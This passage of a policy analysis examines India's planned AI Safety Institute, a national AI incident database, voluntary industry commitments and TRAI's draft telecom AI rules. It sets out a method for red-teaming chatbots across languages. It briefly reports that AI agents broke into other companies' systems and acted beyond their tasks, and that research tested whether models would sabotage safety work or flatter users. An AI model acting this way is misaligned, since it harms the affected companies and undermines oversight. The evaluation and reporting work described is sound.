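The AIGEG and its expert committee have no laboratory, so another body has to test the AI systems they discuss. Jain, Thakur and Agarwal want India's AI Safety Institute (AISI) to be the main centre for evaluating systems across all sectors. They also want it to develop tools to authenticate content, measure bias and improve cybersecurity, to write risk reports and compliance reviews, and to work with similar institutes abroad.

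Many of the white paper's other proposals depend on the institute. If the law requires a lender to test its credit model for bias but lets the lender choose the test, the lender has a reason to choose one the model passes. A competent public institute could set the test instead. According to Public TV, an Indian news channel, the white paper says that the success of any policy depends on effective implementation. The government has been slow to implement this proposal.

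### Announced in 2025, still unfinished in late 2026

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment argued for an Indian AI safety institute. India had joined two international statements, at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, that endorsed the idea of such institutes. Carnegie expected companies to support an institute because good domestic testing might prevent burdensome regulation and make it easier to sell Indian systems abroad.

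That December, Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the upper house of Parliament, asked whether the government saw the institute as an adviser rather than a regulator, and how it would choose the members. The junior IT minister answered neither question. The written reply, MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), describes fellowships, computing power and plans for data labs in 27 towns, but on the institute it mentions only a consultation about the "framework, scope, and operational model".

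Vaishnaw announced the institute at the end of January 2025, at the same event as a scheme to provide more than 18,000 AI chips. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) explains that the IndiaAI Mission would incubate the institute on a "hub and spoke" model. Universities, research bodies and companies would join a central hub and take on projects that use Indian data and consider the country's languages and social conditions.

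This design is cheap and uses experts who already have jobs. It suits two-year research projects, such as developing a new method for measuring bias, better than urgent testing, because professors with classes to teach can't easily make time when a company offers a new model for a fortnight. A developer that lends out an unreleased model will also want to know exactly who can use it, which is harder to guarantee across a dozen campuses than in one secure office.

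Official sources disagree about whether the institute exists. In a call for partner institutions, IndiaAI wrote that the government had established it. According to the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), MeitY told the committee that the IndiaAI Mission had launched it within the mission's first year. But on 7 October 2026, 20 months after the institute was announced, the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said that the mission intended to fund more projects once the institute was formally constituted, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). A week earlier, a newspaper had published an opinion article headed *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026).

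AISI most likely exists as a programme within the mission but not yet as an organisation. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have named a director, published an evaluation of an AI model or signed a testing agreement with a developer.

### Thirteen projects on a small budget

The mission has funded 13 projects on safe and trusted AI. It chose the first eight from more than 2,000 responses and another five from over 400 proposals. The first group includes the unlearning project at IIT Jodhpur, work on bias in healthcare at the National Institute of Technology in Raipur, and a toolkit called ParakhAI for "participatory" audits. In such audits, the people affected by a system usually help decide what auditors should check.

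The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, which wrote the government's voluntary standard on AI bias, is a partner in three of the eight projects. One deals with privacy in machine learning, another with fairness tools, and the third, Track-LLM, with a framework for testing large language models. The partnership is useful because the centre can turn a successful research method into a standard.

The parliamentary committee asked MeitY what four of the first eight projects had achieved. MeitY's reply mostly listed the projects' titles and the organisations running them. It gave one result, an initial method from IIT Roorkee for balancing training data. If a hospital's records cover 900 male heart patients and 100 female ones, such a method adjusts the data so that a model does not learn mainly from the men. This research is worthwhile, but it is quite different from testing a chatbot that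 millions of Indians use.

A small budget is part of the explanation. The IndiaAI Mission has ₹103.7 billion over five years, of which the Safe and Trusted AI programme gets ₹204.6 million, or 0.2 per cent. The mission set aside five times as much for overheads and contingencies. If the programme's money were divided equally among the 13 projects, each would get about ₹16 million over five years, and nothing would be left for the institute. An increase may be difficult to get soon, since *IT committee flags funding cuts and delays* reports that the government halved the mission's overall funding for 2026–27.

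Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained in October that India had yet to produce "a single AI safety benchmark". A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, which lets different people compare models. MeitY told the parliamentary committee that developers had often trained foreign models on data from English-speaking countries, and that this data did not adequately represent India's languages and cultures. India has a good reason to want its own benchmarks, because a model's safeguards may therefore work less well in those languages.

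### How to test a model in Tamil

techUK (2024), a British industry association, lists red teaming, uplift studies and agent tests among the tests that safety institutes use. An uplift study measures how much a model would help someone do harm, for example by comparing people who have access to it with people who have only a search engine. In an agent test, testers give the model software tools and a task and see what it can do by itself.

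Comparing a chatbot's answers across languages would suit India and needs no special access. To test whether a popular chatbot gives harmful answers more often in Tamil than in English, for example, AISI could proceed as follows.

1. **Write the requests.** Experts write 1,000 harmful requests, including some that are particularly relevant to India, such as how to forge a caste certificate.
2. **Translate them.** Native speakers put each request into the Tamil that people actually type, which may mean Roman letters and some English words. A stiff translation might confuse the chatbot and make it look safer than it is.
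3. **Ask the chatbot.** The testers put each request to the same version of the chatbot in both languages, with the same settings.
4. **Grade the answers.** Two fluent speakers independently judge whether each answer would help someone do harm, and a third settles any disagreement.
5. **Check for excessive caution.** The testers repeat the exercise with harmless requests, because a chatbot that refuses everything in Tamil would get a perfect safety score and be useless.

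Imagine that the results for the harmful requests are these:

| | Harmful answer in Tamil | Safe answer in Tamil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful answer in English** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| **Safe answer in English** | 25 | 955 | 980 |
| **Total** | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The harmful-answer rate is 2 per cent in English and 4 per cent in Tamil. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the testers look at the 30 requests that got a harmful answer in only one language, which split 25 to 5. If language made no difference, each of these requests would be equally likely to have its harmful answer in English or Tamil. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen about once in 3,000 tries, so chance is a poor explanation.

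The testers can also estimate how large the gap is. Let *b* be the number of requests that produced a harmful answer only in Tamil, *c* the number that did so only in English, and *n* the number of requests. An approximate 95 per cent range for the gap is

(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

With these figures, the gap is between 0.9 and 3.1 percentage points. A test of 200 requests with the same rates would have been too small to rule out chance. Only six requests would have given different results, five of them worse in Tamil, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance about 22 per cent of the time.

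Asking the same questions in both languages makes the test more efficient. If AISI used a different set of requests for each language, it would need the following numbers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level:

| Rate in English | Rate in Tamil | Requests needed in each language |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | about 3,800 |
| 2% | 4% | about 1,140 |
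| 2% | 7% | about 270 |

With matched requests that overlap as in the example, about 590 would be enough to detect the gap between 2 and 4 per cent.

AISI would need a stricter threshold if it tested all 22 languages listed in India's constitution. At the 5 per cent level, about one of the 22 would look worse than English by chance even if the chatbot worked equally well in all of them. A simple correction is to divide 5 per cent by 22, so that a result counts only if chance would produce it less than once in 440 tests. The hypothetical Tamil result would still count.

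AISI should decide how large a gap is acceptable before seeing the results, so that neither the company nor the government can change the limit afterwards. It might treat a doubling of the rate as a failure for common harms such as fraud. For instructions that could help someone kill many people, one detailed answer would be enough to raise the alarm, whatever the average.

A test like this is affordable. Grading would take about 2,300 hours, a little more than one person's working year, if 1,000 requests were each asked in 23 languages (the 22 and English) and two graders spent three minutes each on every answer. Writing, translating and checking for excessive caution would add to that, but the test would still cost much less than building an AI model. AISI could publish some of the requests as India's first safety benchmark and keep the rest secret, so that companies could not train their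 models to pass.

### The British and American institutes

Britain's institute is the obvious model for India's, though it began with far more money. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes the institute as the next step after a Frontier AI Taskforce in which Britain had invested more than any other country had in such work. The taskforce's initial budget was £100 million, roughly 50 times what India has set aside over five years for its whole Safe and Trusted AI programme.

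The money paid for staff whom AI companies take seriously. Within about a year, the AI Security Institute, as the British body is now called, had built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams, published results for four large language models and tested several models before release. In 2026 the institute tested the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyber-attacks. The institute has also studied whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and whether the wording of a question makes them more likely to flatter the user.

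The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. EA Crux Project's *US AISI* explains that being part of NIST gives the centre credibility with industry but no power to enforce its standards or block a dangerous model.

| | India | Britain | United States |
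|---|---|---|---|
| Home | IndiaAI Mission, under MeitY | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, under the Department of Commerce |
| Early funding | Part of ₹204.6 million over five years | £100 million for its forerunner in 2023 | Up to $10 million in 2024 |
| Access to unreleased models | No announced agreement | Tests before release, by agreement with companies | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024 |
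| Basis for its work with developers | Partnerships and funded projects | Voluntary cooperation | Voluntary cooperation |

Britain and the United States therefore obtained access without a law requiring companies to provide it. Their advantage over India is their money, expertise and relationships with developers.

Microsoft's May 2026 agreement with the British institute covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards, along with research on how society can withstand the effects of AI. Its January 2025 agreement with IndiaAI, by contrast, was to train 500,000 people in AI skills and set up teaching labs. IndiaAI also has agreements with OpenAI and Meta, among others. MeitY told the parliamentary committee that these partnerships would support Indian applications, skills, research, datasets and start-ups, but did not mention safety testing. India already has a relationship with these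 companies, so it could at least ask for a testing agreement.

### Testing without a right of access

The main objection to AISI as planned is that it would depend on companies' goodwill. Anyone can test a public chatbot, but only the developer can provide a model before release, a version without its safety filters, or records of how it behaved in internal tests. A company can refuse to provide these, offer access only if it sees the report first, or stop cooperating after a bad result. The institute may soften its findings if it fears losing access.

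This is a particular problem for the compliance reviews in the white paper. A developer might willingly show a research institute a weakness in its model if the two were going to fix it together, but would be much less willing if the institute then wrote a review that a regulator could use to fine the developer. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends that Britain make its institute independent, technical and non-regulatory, which would help avoid this conflict. India could do the same by having AISI design the tests and leaving compliance decisions to bodies such as the Reserve Bank, which can already demand information from the companies they regulate.

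The reply to the objection is that skill and cooperation can come first. Britain's record supports this, since its institute tested unreleased models within about a year of opening. But developers had reasons to cooperate with the British team, which was well funded and knew things about dangerous capabilities that they did not. India's AISI cannot yet offer that expertise, but it could offer knowledge of Indian languages, which developers need because India is one of their largest markets. At the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, participating organisations voluntarily committed to evaluate their models in more languages and to work with local experts on languages that existing tests neglect. Each organisation may choose its own languages and tests, so a respected Indian benchmark could have considerable influence.

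Foreign institutes have already started on this work. In November 2024, ten members, including Britain, the United States, Singapore and Kenya but not India, launched an international network of safety institutes. A month later, Tech Policy Press's *India's AI Safety Institute* suggested that an Indian institute could be the first in the Global South and a bridge between rich and poor countries. In 2025, Singapore's institute led a joint test of two open models in ten languages, including Telugu, the main language of Telangana. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the report on the test, found that the strength of the models' safeguards and the reliability of AI graders both varied by language.

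According to the opinion article in Hindustan Times, others will define AI safety for the developing world if India waits. The Telugu test suggests this worry is reasonable, although India also benefits from other countries' work and can reuse their methods. Shrivastava has a similar concern about diplomacy. After the American and Chinese presidents agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents, he said India and other countries should help shape any resulting rules. Published tests would give Indian negotiators something to contribute.

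AISI could also gain access to models without relying on companies' goodwill. MeitY says the IndiaAI Mission arranged more than 34,000 AI chips in its first year and backed four Indian companies that are building foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products rely. The Mission could require a safety test before release as a condition of that support. This would need no new law, and it would give AISI's staff practice on unreleased models from companies that have a strong reason to cooperate. Government departments could likewise refuse to buy AI systems that AISI had not tested.

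Neither condition would apply to a foreign developer that wanted no Indian subsidy or government contract. For such companies, India would have to rely on persuasion or pass a law. Business Standard paraphrased Shrivastava as citing Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, as evidence of a "dire need" for proper regulation and guardrails. AISI could not have examined either developer's system before release without the developer's consent. MeitY's delayed consultation paper would be a good place to ask whether the institute should have the right to examine models before release without consent, and which ones.

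## The national AI incident database

Testing by AISI could find many faults in an AI system, but some appear only after hospitals, banks and welfare offices start using it. The white paper therefore proposes a national database of AI incidents. According to *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026), it would record safety failures, biased outcomes and security breaches reported by public bodies, companies, researchers and civil society. KNN India also lists misuse. The database would be modelled partly on a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Jain, Thakur and Agarwal want to adapt that monitor to India's sectors.

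Before the white paper, the draft guidelines of January 2025 gave a technical secretariat the job of running such a database (Raju and Ravindran, 2025). Raju and Ravindran's paper, *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, is a detailed public plan for how the database could work. Geetha Raju is a policy analyst at IIT Madras, and Ravindran chaired MeitY's drafting committee.

MeitY's committee wanted a "federated" system. Sector regulators or other authorised bodies would keep their own databases in a common format, and a national system would search them all. Suppose ten hospitals in different states use the same software to look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Each finds two or three missed cases a year, which its doctors attribute to chance. A search across all ten might reveal a pattern that no single hospital could have seen, with 20 of the 25 missed cases on images from one old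 model of X-ray machine.

The search works only if the hospitals describe their failures the same way. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the government standards body that also wrote the bias standard, drafted a common format in 2025, starting with telecoms and other digital infrastructure. Each report would list the AI application, cause, location, sector and severity of harm, according to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*. The centre planned to extend the format to other sectors and propose it internationally. A related research paper, *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), adds finer categories, such as network disruptions and failures of connected devices. The hospitals would need their own categories, including the make of the X-ray machine.

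### What counts as an AI incident

MeitY's committee used the OECD's definition of an AI incident: an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, their rights, property, communities or the environment, or it may be disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not done so.

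| Event | Category |
|---|---|
| The software misses tuberculosis, and the patient goes untreated for months | AI incident |
| The software misses it, but a radiologist notices before the patient leaves | Near miss |
| An engineer discovers that the software often fails on images from old machines | AI hazard |
| The hospital's appointment program loses a booking through a coding error | Ordinary software fault |
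| A thief copies patients' scans with a stolen password | Cyber breach |

Some events are both cyber breaches and AI incidents, such as when an attacker tampers with AI software that screens for tuberculosis so that it misses cases. It is harder to separate AI from ordinary software. A welfare office might confuse two people because of a crude spelling rule or because of machine learning, but the harm is the same and the victims can seldom tell which was responsible. The database should probably accept reports from people who only suspect that AI was involved, and have its staff determine whether it was.

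Researchers disagree about how serious an event must be to count as an incident. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, want telecom companies to report failures that fall well short of a disaster, such as a spam filter that blocks genuine messages or a network that gradually gets worse as its AI model becomes outdated. Raju and Ravindran go further and include reputational and emotional harm, misinformation and "unforeseen behaviour". Read literally, their definition would cover a large share of chatbot mistakes. A broad definition does little harm while reporting is voluntary, because staff can ignore trivial reports. If reporting becomes a legal duty, the definition will need to be narrower, or companies will report everything to be safe.

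### How existing databases find their cases

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news articles through a media intelligence agency, and software sorts them into incidents and hazards. Raju and Ravindran warn that the language models involved can mislabel cases. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes plans to accept direct submissions and add court rulings. The OECD says it also wrote a common reporting format, cutting 88 possible criteria to 29, of which seven are compulsory. Raju and Ravindran object that the format leaves out technical details of a system's design and purpose.

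The AI Incident Database, an independent project, combines automated news searches with an online form that anyone can fill in. It can include cases that no newspaper has covered, but only if someone knows about the database and submits a report.

Both methods are biased towards harm that is already visible. Agarwal and Nene point out that news searches cannot find failures that companies have kept private. They also note that many cases in public databases concern social media or demographic bias, and few concern infrastructure.

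Other cases go unrecorded because of language and distance. The OECD's monitor relies on what Raju and Ravindran call "reputable international news outlets". If a face-recognition system fails to recognise an elderly woman in a village in Odisha and she loses a month's pension, any journalist who writes about her will probably be local and write in Odia. She is also unlikely to fill in an English form on an American website. Raju and Ravindran suggest forms in regional languages, reports through WhatsApp, a free telephone line and local helpers. The telephone line may matter most, because the other options mostly require her to read or to live near a helper.

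The monitor also includes events in which nobody was harmed. OECD's *India's CERT-In Issues High-Severity Warning on AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) is an April entry based on a warning about AI-assisted cyberattacks, with the note "No specific incidents reported". OECD's *India's Chief Economic Adviser Calls for Proactive AI Safety in Finance* (2026) is an August entry based on a speech, included because the speaker had discussed possible future harm. Such entries are reasonable in a list of hazards, but counting them as incidents would exaggerate the harm AI has done in India.

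### Why a rising count may be good news

The number of incidents in a database depends on how many happen and on how many people report:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share reported

The number of incidents recorded in the database can rise even when fewer happen, if people report a larger share of them. Suppose 2,000 incidents happen in India in the database's first year and people report 5 per cent of them, so the database records 100. In the second year only 1,600 happen, but a telephone line and some publicity raise the share reported to 20 per cent, so the database records 320. Raju and Ravindran reproduce a chart from Stanford University's AI Index to show a "drastic increase in AI incidents", but the chart counts reported incidents, so some of the increase may come from better reporting.

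Incident counts can also rise because AI is used more, even as the rate of harm falls. If hospitals go from reading one million X-rays a year with AI to five million, and harmful mistakes rise from 100 to 300, the rate falls from 10 to 6 per 100,000 X-rays. The database should therefore collect data from large users on how often they use a system as well as how often it fails.

Statisticians can also estimate the number of unreported cases by comparing two sources. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. Suppose hospitals report 60 harmful mistakes, patients report 40 through the telephone line, and 12 mistakes appear on both lists. The estimate is

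total = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The hospitals reported 12 of the patients' 40 cases, or 30 per cent. If they also reported 30 per cent of all cases, their 60 reports imply a total of 200. The two lists together contain 88 different cases, so about 112 are missing. This assumes that cases on one list are no more likely than other cases to be on the second. In practice, a death is more likely than a short delay to appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The method also cannot account for people who can reach neither the hospital nor the telephone line, such as a patient who dies at home without a diagnosis.

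### A specimen record

On 10 November 2025 a bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi killed more than a dozen people. AI Incident Database's *General public of India* page lists an allegation that a suspect had asked OpenAI's ChatGPT for help with making a bomb and received it. The source is press coverage citing the National Investigation Agency, India's counter-terrorism police. From that entry, an Indian database could start a record like this:

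| Field | First version of the record |
|---|---|
| System | ChatGPT (OpenAI to supply the version) |
| Developer and deployer | OpenAI |
| Alleged failure | The chatbot gave a suspect guidance on making a bomb |
| Harm | Deaths and injuries, if the guidance contributed to the bombing |
| People affected | Those killed and injured, and their families |
| Cause | Unproven: a safety filter may have failed, or the suspect may have disguised his requests |
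| Severity | "Severe" on Raju and Ravindran's scale, which covers 1 to 99 deaths |
| Evidence | An allegation by investigators, reported in the press |
| Remedy | Obtain the conversations, repeat the requests in a secure test and correct any filter that fails |

The severity field is misleading by itself. The bombing was severe, but how much the chatbot contributed is much less certain. If the suspect could have found the same instructions in an old manual, a better filter would not have saved anyone. The record should have a second field for the AI system's contribution that allows "unknown" as an answer.

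"People affected" also needs to be more specific than it is in the existing entry. The AI Incident Database lists the harmed party as the "General public of India", which doesn't help readers find out which groups AI harms most.

To fill in the cause, the database's staff would need the original conversations. When Raju and Ravindran tried harmful prompts on a chatbot, it sometimes marked a prompt as a breach of its rules and hid the text, which left nothing for an outsider to check. Only the company has the full log. The staff could ask OpenAI for it, but would need a legal power to demand it. While a criminal case is open, they would also have to keep the conversations out of the public record, to protect the trial and because the conversations might contain usable instructions.

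### Penalties, names and the duty to act

MeitY's committee wanted organisations to report their own incidents confidentially and "without the threat of penalties". Agarwal and Nene list barriers that might otherwise keep companies silent. Companies fear for their reputations, do not know what liability they might incur, and often lack staff who can work out why a model failed. They can also learn from competitors' reports without submitting their own. If one hospital honestly reports 30 mistakes and its neighbour reports none, patients may conclude that the neighbour is safer.

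Raju and Ravindran would make reporting compulsory for high-risk systems and voluntary for the rest. They acknowledge that India has no official classification for deciding which systems are high-risk. CERT-In may have started one in November 2026, when it sorted AI systems into four levels of risk for security audits. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) reports that small firms are not exempt from the requirements for the high-risk and critical levels. But those levels are meant for security, and a secure welfare system can still reject the wrong families.

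Compulsory reporting complicates penalties. Raju and Ravindran want regulators to be able to fine a company or shut down its system after a serious incident, but a company that expects a fine will describe its failure as vaguely as the law allows. American aviation has a partial solution. Pilots can report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the reports. The aviation regulator generally does not punish a pilot for an accidental violation that he reported within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

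India could adopt a similar rule that bars regulators from using a company's own report as evidence against it. Regulators could still act on evidence they found elsewhere, and victims could still sue. Parliament would probably have to pass this protection as law, because a guideline would not stop a court from ordering the database's staff to hand over a report.

Raju and Ravindran would remove the names of both the reporter and the company before publishing a case. This encourages companies to be frank, but a hospital choosing X-ray software needs to know which product missed the tuberculosis cases. Their plan also undermines the company's anonymity, because the company would have to post an alert about the incident on its website within a set number of days. It would be simpler to protect the reporter's name permanently and publish the product's name once staff have confirmed the failure.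 The public would also see only part of the database, because MeitY's committee wanted it to hold classified intelligence on cyberattacks and disinformation.

Raju and Ravindran propose three full-time roles for verification: an analyst who checks each report, an editor who removes personal details and makes the wording consistent, and a manager who approves the result. Raju and Ravindran would accept reports without documents or links, and would rank cases by severity before considering how good the evidence is. This is fair to a villager who has no screenshot, but it also means a rival could push a false but alarming report to the front of the queue. A report without evidence should therefore get a quick check before publication.

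The plan is least developed on what happens after staff find a pattern. MeitY's committee described a "feedback loop" in which reports inform policy, but gave nobody a duty to act. Raju and Ravindran propose sending each confirmed case to the company and its regulator, and requiring the company to explain what it has done within "M+K" days, with both numbers to be decided. A fixed trigger would be better. For example, if three hospitals report the same serious failure in one product, the health authority could have 30 days to order a correction or publish its reasons for not doing so.

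This kind of trigger does not help the individual patient. The 2025 Guidelines keep complaints separate from the database, which is sensible because complaints need a response, unlike database records, which only have to be accurate. But the woman in Odisha may think that reporting her lost pension is the same as asking for it back. The staff who take her call should offer to forward the case to the pension office.

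### Compulsory reporting in India and abroad

India already requires reports of several kinds of digital failure, and other jurisdictions have rules that cover AI more directly.

| Rule | What organisations must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| CERT-In's directions of 2022 | Listed cyber incidents | 6 hours |
| India's telecom security rules of 2024 | Security incidents in telecom networks | 6 hours |
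| DPDP Act, from May 2027 | Breaches of personal data | 72 hours for the details |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure |
| US medical device rules | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, including those involving AI software | 30 days for most manufacturers' reports |

One event can fall under several of these rules. If a bank's chatbot reveals customers' account details, the bank may have to tell CERT-In, the Data Protection Board and the Reserve Bank separately. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) describes these parallel duties, which also apply to insurance and power companies. A national AI database with its own form would add another report. The bank would be more likely to cooperate if it could fill in a single form and the system sent the relevant parts to each authority.

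CERT-In's six-hour deadline for reporting an incident starts when an organisation notices the incident or is told about it, according to Mondaq. In September 2026, after AI agents had acted beyond their assigned tasks, MeitY officials told reporters that the existing rule covered such cases ("As it is, an obligation to report exists") and that the ministry was tightening the deadline and the rules on what reports must contain (Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026)).

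The officials were right about agents that break into computer systems, but they would have been wrong about most other AI failures. Agarwal and Nene found that the legal definitions all depend on a security failure, such as unauthorised access or the loss of a service. An AI system that shut down a whole telephone network would probably qualify, but one that gave customers in poor districts a slower connection for years would not, because the service still worked and nobody broke in. The missed tuberculosis cases would also fall outside the rule.

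Even for security incidents, a company can report only what it has noticed. Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) reports that most of the companies targeted by the AI agents in CERT-In's October advisory did not know they had been breached. A shorter reporting deadline would therefore have helped little. Requiring AI developers to tell CERT-In when their agents enter someone else's system would have helped more.

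A six-hour reporting deadline suits an attack that is still spreading, but not a biased lending model, because the bias may take months of data to establish. The EU allows a company to file an incomplete report first and complete it later. India could ask for a brief report within six hours when people are in immediate danger, and a fuller one within a few weeks in all serious cases.

The EU's rule also has gaps. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. Agarwal and Nene argue that this last threshold would miss slow declines in a telephone network. The duty also applies only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. The EU has moved to postpone the main rules for those systems, until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and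 credit scoring, so Article 73 may produce few reports before then. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the Indian government does not appear to have launched the database. The 2025 Guidelines schedule preparations for the short term and a working system for the medium term but give no dates, so it is hard to call the project late. AISI, which would be one of the main users of the data, is also not ready.

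CERT-In has moved faster, issuing guidelines in November 2026 that repeat its existing reporting and log-keeping periods for AI systems and call for continuous monitoring, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026). Hindustan Times noted that the guidelines do not state their legal basis, when they take effect or the consequences of ignoring them. They extend India's cybersecurity system to AI but leave nowhere to report biased or unsafe decisions.

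The government also has to decide who would run the database. Raju and Ravindran want an independent ombudsman, but would place the managing board under the IndiaAI Mission, whose main job is to promote AI. The board would have to publish failures by government departments, perhaps including failures of projects the mission had funded. A body outside MeitY would find it easier to publish these.

The government could start with its own departments, which it can order to report incidents without a new law. Raju and Ravindran propose a public register of the AI systems that government bodies use, including those for welfare, policing and health. A family that lost a benefit could then at least find out whether software had played a part in the decision. If a department reported no incidents for a system used on millions of people, it would have to explain why.

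## Voluntary commitments and the sector regulators

No authority yet requires Indian companies in general to report biased or unsafe AI decisions, and the white paper does not ask Parliament to pass a law requiring this. Jain, Thakur and Agarwal rely on companies to do part of the work voluntarily. Sector regulators, such as the central bank and the telecom regulator, could use their existing powers to require some of the rest.

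### The promises and the incentives

The white paper favours voluntary commitments and industry self-regulation. Its examples, as reported by Lokmat Times, include red-teaming and transparency reports, in which a company typically publishes how it tested a system and what it found. The government would offer financial, technical and regulatory incentives to encourage such measures.

The three categories of incentive are very general. They do not specify how much money is on offer, on what conditions or from which agency, which a start-up needs to know when deciding whether to pay for a red-team exercise. OPSA could provide few of the incentives itself, because MeitY and the regulators control most of the relevant funds and permissions. The promises are also so loose that a company could say it had red-teamed a chatbot after two employees spent an afternoon trying to trick it in English.

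Mohanty, in an article for the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, suggests more definite rewards. Government departments could buy only from companies that have adopted a self-regulatory framework, the IndiaAI Mission could fund only such companies, and regulators could give them access to sandboxes.

Procurement is probably the strongest of these, because it turns a promise into a contract term. If the company skips a promised test, the department can withhold payment. But the incentive is much weaker for small firms. Suppose a proper red-team exercise costs ₹4 million and a qualified bidder has a one-in-four chance of winning. If the contract would bring ₹40 million in profit, the expected gain is ₹10 million, so the test is worth paying for. If it would bring only ₹8 million, the expected gain is ₹2 million, and the company will not bid. Free testing tools would help more than a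 subsidy paid after the contract is won. Mohanty also stresses that voluntary frameworks must be easy for smaller firms to implement.

Reputational pressure works when the people at risk can choose another product. A bank may lose customers if its chatbot reveals their balances. But a pension applicant does not choose the software that assesses her, and the department that buys it may care more about price than about the vendor's reputation.

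Regulators often relax some rules during a sandbox trial, which is valuable to a lender because it has many rules to follow. A company selling software that ranks job applicants gains less, because India has few rules on hiring software.

Companies may also make voluntary commitments in the hope of avoiding or shaping later rules. Begur Bulletin (2026), a legal newsletter, describes the 2025 Guidelines as placing sandboxes, standards and sector-specific amendments after the voluntary stage. MeitY's overdue consultation paper makes new rules more likely but gives companies little idea of what to prepare for.

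Published promises can gain some legal force. If a company advertises that it tests every model for bias but does not, the authorities might treat the advertisement as misleading under the Consumer Protection Act. This would help curb false claims, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague.

### What became of the White House pledges

American experience gives some idea of how well companies keep such promises. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as red-teaming, watermarking and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models. A company scored a point for each indicator that its own public documents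 showed it had met. The scores were based on information available up to 31 December 2024.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 companies earned no points.

The scores probably understate what companies did. Wang and colleagues counted a commitment as unmet when a company had disclosed nothing about it, although only one of the eight commitments required public reporting and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Some others barely develop models of their own, so they had few weights to protect.

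But the study does not show how much the pledges changed companies' behaviour. A company that already paid outsiders to find security flaws could score a point for continuing to do so. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. These companies have large safety teams and attract a lot of public attention. An Indian start-up with 20 employees has neither, so the American average may overstate what voluntary commitments would achieve in India.

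Wang and colleagues recommend that governments make commitments precise, fit them to each company's role, and let the public verify them, for example through a report six months after signing. The white paper's transparency reports could meet this standard if the government specified what they must contain. A company might promise to publish, by a given date, how many harmful requests it had tested in Hindi, Tamil and Bengali and how many had succeeded. Readers could then check whether the company had kept its promise and compare its results with those of its competitors.

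### The telecom regulator's draft

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) has gone further towards turning general principles into duties. It had proposed a much bigger change in 2023, when, according to Legal 500, it recommended an independent statutory authority for AI and data, with legally binding obligations for high-risk uses in every sector. The government did not create that authority.

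On 14 September 2026 TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, told telecom companies that they needed to assess risks, keep logs of AI decisions and test models before using them, as The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026) reports. On 30 October TRAI published draft guidelines that would require much of this.

The draft covers licensed telecom companies, and others authorised to build or run networks, if they use or plan to use AI in their networks or services. EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026) gives the most detailed account of their duties. Spam filtering illustrates how these duties would work. Operators report blocking about 400 million spam calls a day with AI, according to Digital Watch's *Trusted Connections*. If one blocked call in a thousand were genuine, 400,000 such calls would fail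 every day. For example, the software might misclassify a clinic that phones hundreds of patients about their appointments as a spammer and start blocking its calls.

1. **Classification.** The operator's board would approve an AI policy that sorts systems into high, medium and low risk. The policy would consider how much the network depends on a system, what is at stake financially and operationally, and how the system could affect consumers.
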